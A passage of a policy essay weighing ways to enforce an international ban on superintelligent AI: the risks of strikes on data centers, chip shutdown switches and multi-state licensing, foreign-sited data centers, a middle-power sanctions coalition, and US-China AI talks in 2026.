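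The other probabilities depend on the target. For a mid-sized country without nuclear weapons, s would be high and q low. China could replace lost chips within months, so s would be low unless the attackers also bombed its chip factories, and that would raise q. The comparison therefore least supports a strike on a superpower, where Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war would matter most.

If a strike caused only a short delay, the coalition might also have to strike again. If each strike carried a 3% risk of nuclear war, ten strikes would carry a combined risk of about 26%.

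The result also depends on how much weight future generations get. If extinction counts as a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, every figure in the last column rises a hundredfold. All but one then exceed 100%, which means that bombing would be justified under the formula even if nuclear war were certain to follow. Some people would accept that conclusion, while the critics would take it as evidence that nobody should decide this way. The formula also leaves out two possibilities. A nuclear war might itself halt AI development, which favors a strike, and a government under attack might rush a backup project with less testing, which counts against one.

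Yudkowsky could answer that the threat is meant to make strikes unnecessary. If it deterred nine out of ten potential defectors, and a strike on the tenth had a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war, the average risk per potential defector would be 2%. But a nuclear-armed defector may not believe the threat. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe at the risk of nuclear war, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that it would sacrifice New York to save Paris. American troops in Europe made the promise more believable, because a Soviet invasion would have killed many of them. A coalition enforcing an AI ban would have no troops in the defector's data centers to make its threat similarly believable.

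### Shutdown switches

Some proposals would let other states stop a superpower's chips without bombing them. With mutual shutdown switches, for instance, the United States and China could each turn off the other's declared data centers.

If a switch needs an off signal to stop the chips, the host can defeat it by blocking the connection. A safer design keeps the chips running only while they receive regular approval from the other government, so cutting the connection also stops them. Each approval has to expire quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. With a fresh 30-day approval, it could complete the run even if the other government refused to renew. With daily approvals, the chips would stop within a day of a refusal.

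The host would still control the building. If the switch were a relay on the power supply, the host's electricians could wire around it, perhaps within days. Seals and cameras could reveal the work, but the other government would then have to decide how to respond to a superpower that had just disabled the switch. A switch inside the chip would be harder to bypass, though neither kind would affect a hidden data center.

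Other states might also use the switches for reasons unrelated to ASI. In a war or a trade dispute, the United States could turn off the computers that Chinese hospitals and banks rely on, and China could do the same to the United States. Both would have a reason for restraint, but the United States has far more AI compute and would lose more if both countries' systems were shut down. Hackers who gained control of the switches could stop both countries' data centers at once.

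### Chips that need several states' approval

A group of states could share control of chips through a licensing system built into them. Each chip would store the digital keys of several governments and would run only with a current license that enough of those governments had signed. Each license could cover a fixed number of operations, so that a state could not stockpile approvals for a large training run.

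Requiring fewer signatures to keep the chips running makes unintended shutdowns less likely but defection easier. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each has an independent 5% chance in any month of refusing to sign for reasons unrelated to ASI, such as an election or a trade dispute. If all five must sign, the chips stop in about 23% of months. If any three signatures are enough, they stop in about 0.1% of months, but a defector with a key would need only two friendly governments to sign with it to keep its project running.

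Neither the United States nor China would easily trust a chip lock that the other designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. Both governments would have to examine the lock's design and watch production, since a hidden flaw could let one of them unlock its own chips or disable everyone else's.

Replacing the chips now in use with locked ones would be expensive and take years. A country with good laboratories might also learn to unlock its chips, and China could make chips without locks. Licensing would probably work best against a state that could do neither, and such a state would also be easier to stop in other ways.

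### Data centers in third countries

The superpowers could instead keep their largest data centers in other countries. If the United States broke the ban, the host could cut the power, admit inspectors or seize the chips. Bombing the data centers would also be less likely to cause a nuclear war, because they would not be on American soil. Iranian drones hit American-owned data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons, though the two countries were already at war.

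A country hosting a data center would need enough independence to act against the data center's owner. A small state that relied on American protection might hesitate to cut off an American company, and the United States could use force against a state that tried. When Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in 1956, Britain and France invaded alongside Israel. American financial pressure helped force them out, but nobody could put similar pressure on the United States. The host could also seize the data center to build ASI itself.

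Forethought, a research organization, mentions putting American data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Destroying one in orbit need not kill anyone, but the debris could damage other satellites for years. Wherever the data centers were, their owner could copy the model weights home before anyone seized or destroyed the hardware. The owner would then need domestic chips only to run the model, not to train it.

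Switches, licensed chips and foreign sites all require the defector's consent before it defects. The United States or China might agree to them to reassure a rival it feared, but these measures could not stop a government that had refused them from the beginning.

### A coalition of middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a binding agreement that could begin without either superpower. It argues that middle powers cannot win a race to ASI or persuade a superpower to stop on their own. They may therefore make what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects their independence after it wins. The wager does nothing about the risk of extinction, because the superpower would still control how ASI was developed.

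The agreement would add incentives to a verification system like the one in MIRI's treaty. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous AI research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, so outsiders would know the consequences. Every member would impose the penalty at the same time, so any retaliation would be spread across the whole coalition.

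The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, countries could sign without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. By rough 2025 figures, the European Union and Britain together have a little over 20% of world output but about 6% of the population. The European Union and India together would pass both thresholds.

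As more countries joined, members would have access to a larger market and staying out would become more expensive. Each superpower could also hurt the other by joining the coalition. The authors hope these incentives would eventually make cooperation more attractive than racing. But the first superpower to join would have to stop its own project while its rival's continued, and might not trust sanctions to stop the rival in time.

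The proposal also allows force in extreme cases. Members would recognize the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so any of them could claim a right of self-defense. They would not have to act on it, and their declaration could not remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter. Among the middle powers, Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but their arsenals are much smaller than America's, and it is hard to imagine France striking an American data center. Forethought recommends that middle powers keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, mainly for leverage in negotiations.

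The authors concede that the plan depends on timing. Early on, diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough. Once a superpower believes that ASI is close and will bring total victory, it may accept even full isolation for a time. One commenter thought American or Chinese leaders would endure enormous losses if they expected ASI within two to five years. One of the authors replied that the most severe sanctions might still slow the projects and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrent, and thought the deterrent had a good chance of working. That may be optimistic, since a government that expected to be invulnerable within a few years might not fear the deterrent.

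### Picking off the members

The coalition is supposed to share the burden of retaliation, but the same commenter argued that Washington could approach members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. For example, it could offer one country lower tariffs and threaten another with the loss of military protection.

The author called this a good point and said the first version had left it out for lack of time. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but the author thought everything depended on leaders believing in the danger. A government would be hard to tempt if it expected to lose its independence to an American superintelligence even in the best case. Leaders with weaker motives might give in easily.

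Recent experience supports the objection. Between May and July 2025, Britain, Japan, the European Union and South Korea each reached a separate tariff deal with Trump instead of retaliating together. Japan, South Korea and most European countries also depend on American nuclear protection. The European Union negotiates on trade as a bloc, but every member government must agree to its foreign-policy sanctions, so Washington might need to win over only one to block an embargo.

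Penalties for leaving would work only while enough countries stayed to impose them. A single country that left might suffer heavily, but if several large members threatened to leave at once, the others would have few ways to punish them. China could also use access to its market and its exports of rare earths as leverage, especially over countries that trade more with China than with the United States.

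### US-China talks in late 2026

An agreement between the United States and China would make most of these measures less necessary. The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. That discussion did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

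Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at a Washington summit later that month. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or how much each side would disclose.

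The White House calls the US-China talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese name quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about ASI.

Neither Trump nor Xi has accepted a limit on AI development. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development,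 according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. In an interview the next day, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also argued that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

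None of the announced measures caps the size of training runs or provides for inspections. The promise about military decisions would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration in Shenzhen affirming that nuclear war must never be fought and promising to discuss nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

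The incident channel could still help in a crisis. If American satellites spotted a suspicious data center, Washington could ask about it before deciding on sabotage, and Beijing could answer. MIRI's gradual approach would begin with joint research on verification, which the two governments have not announced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
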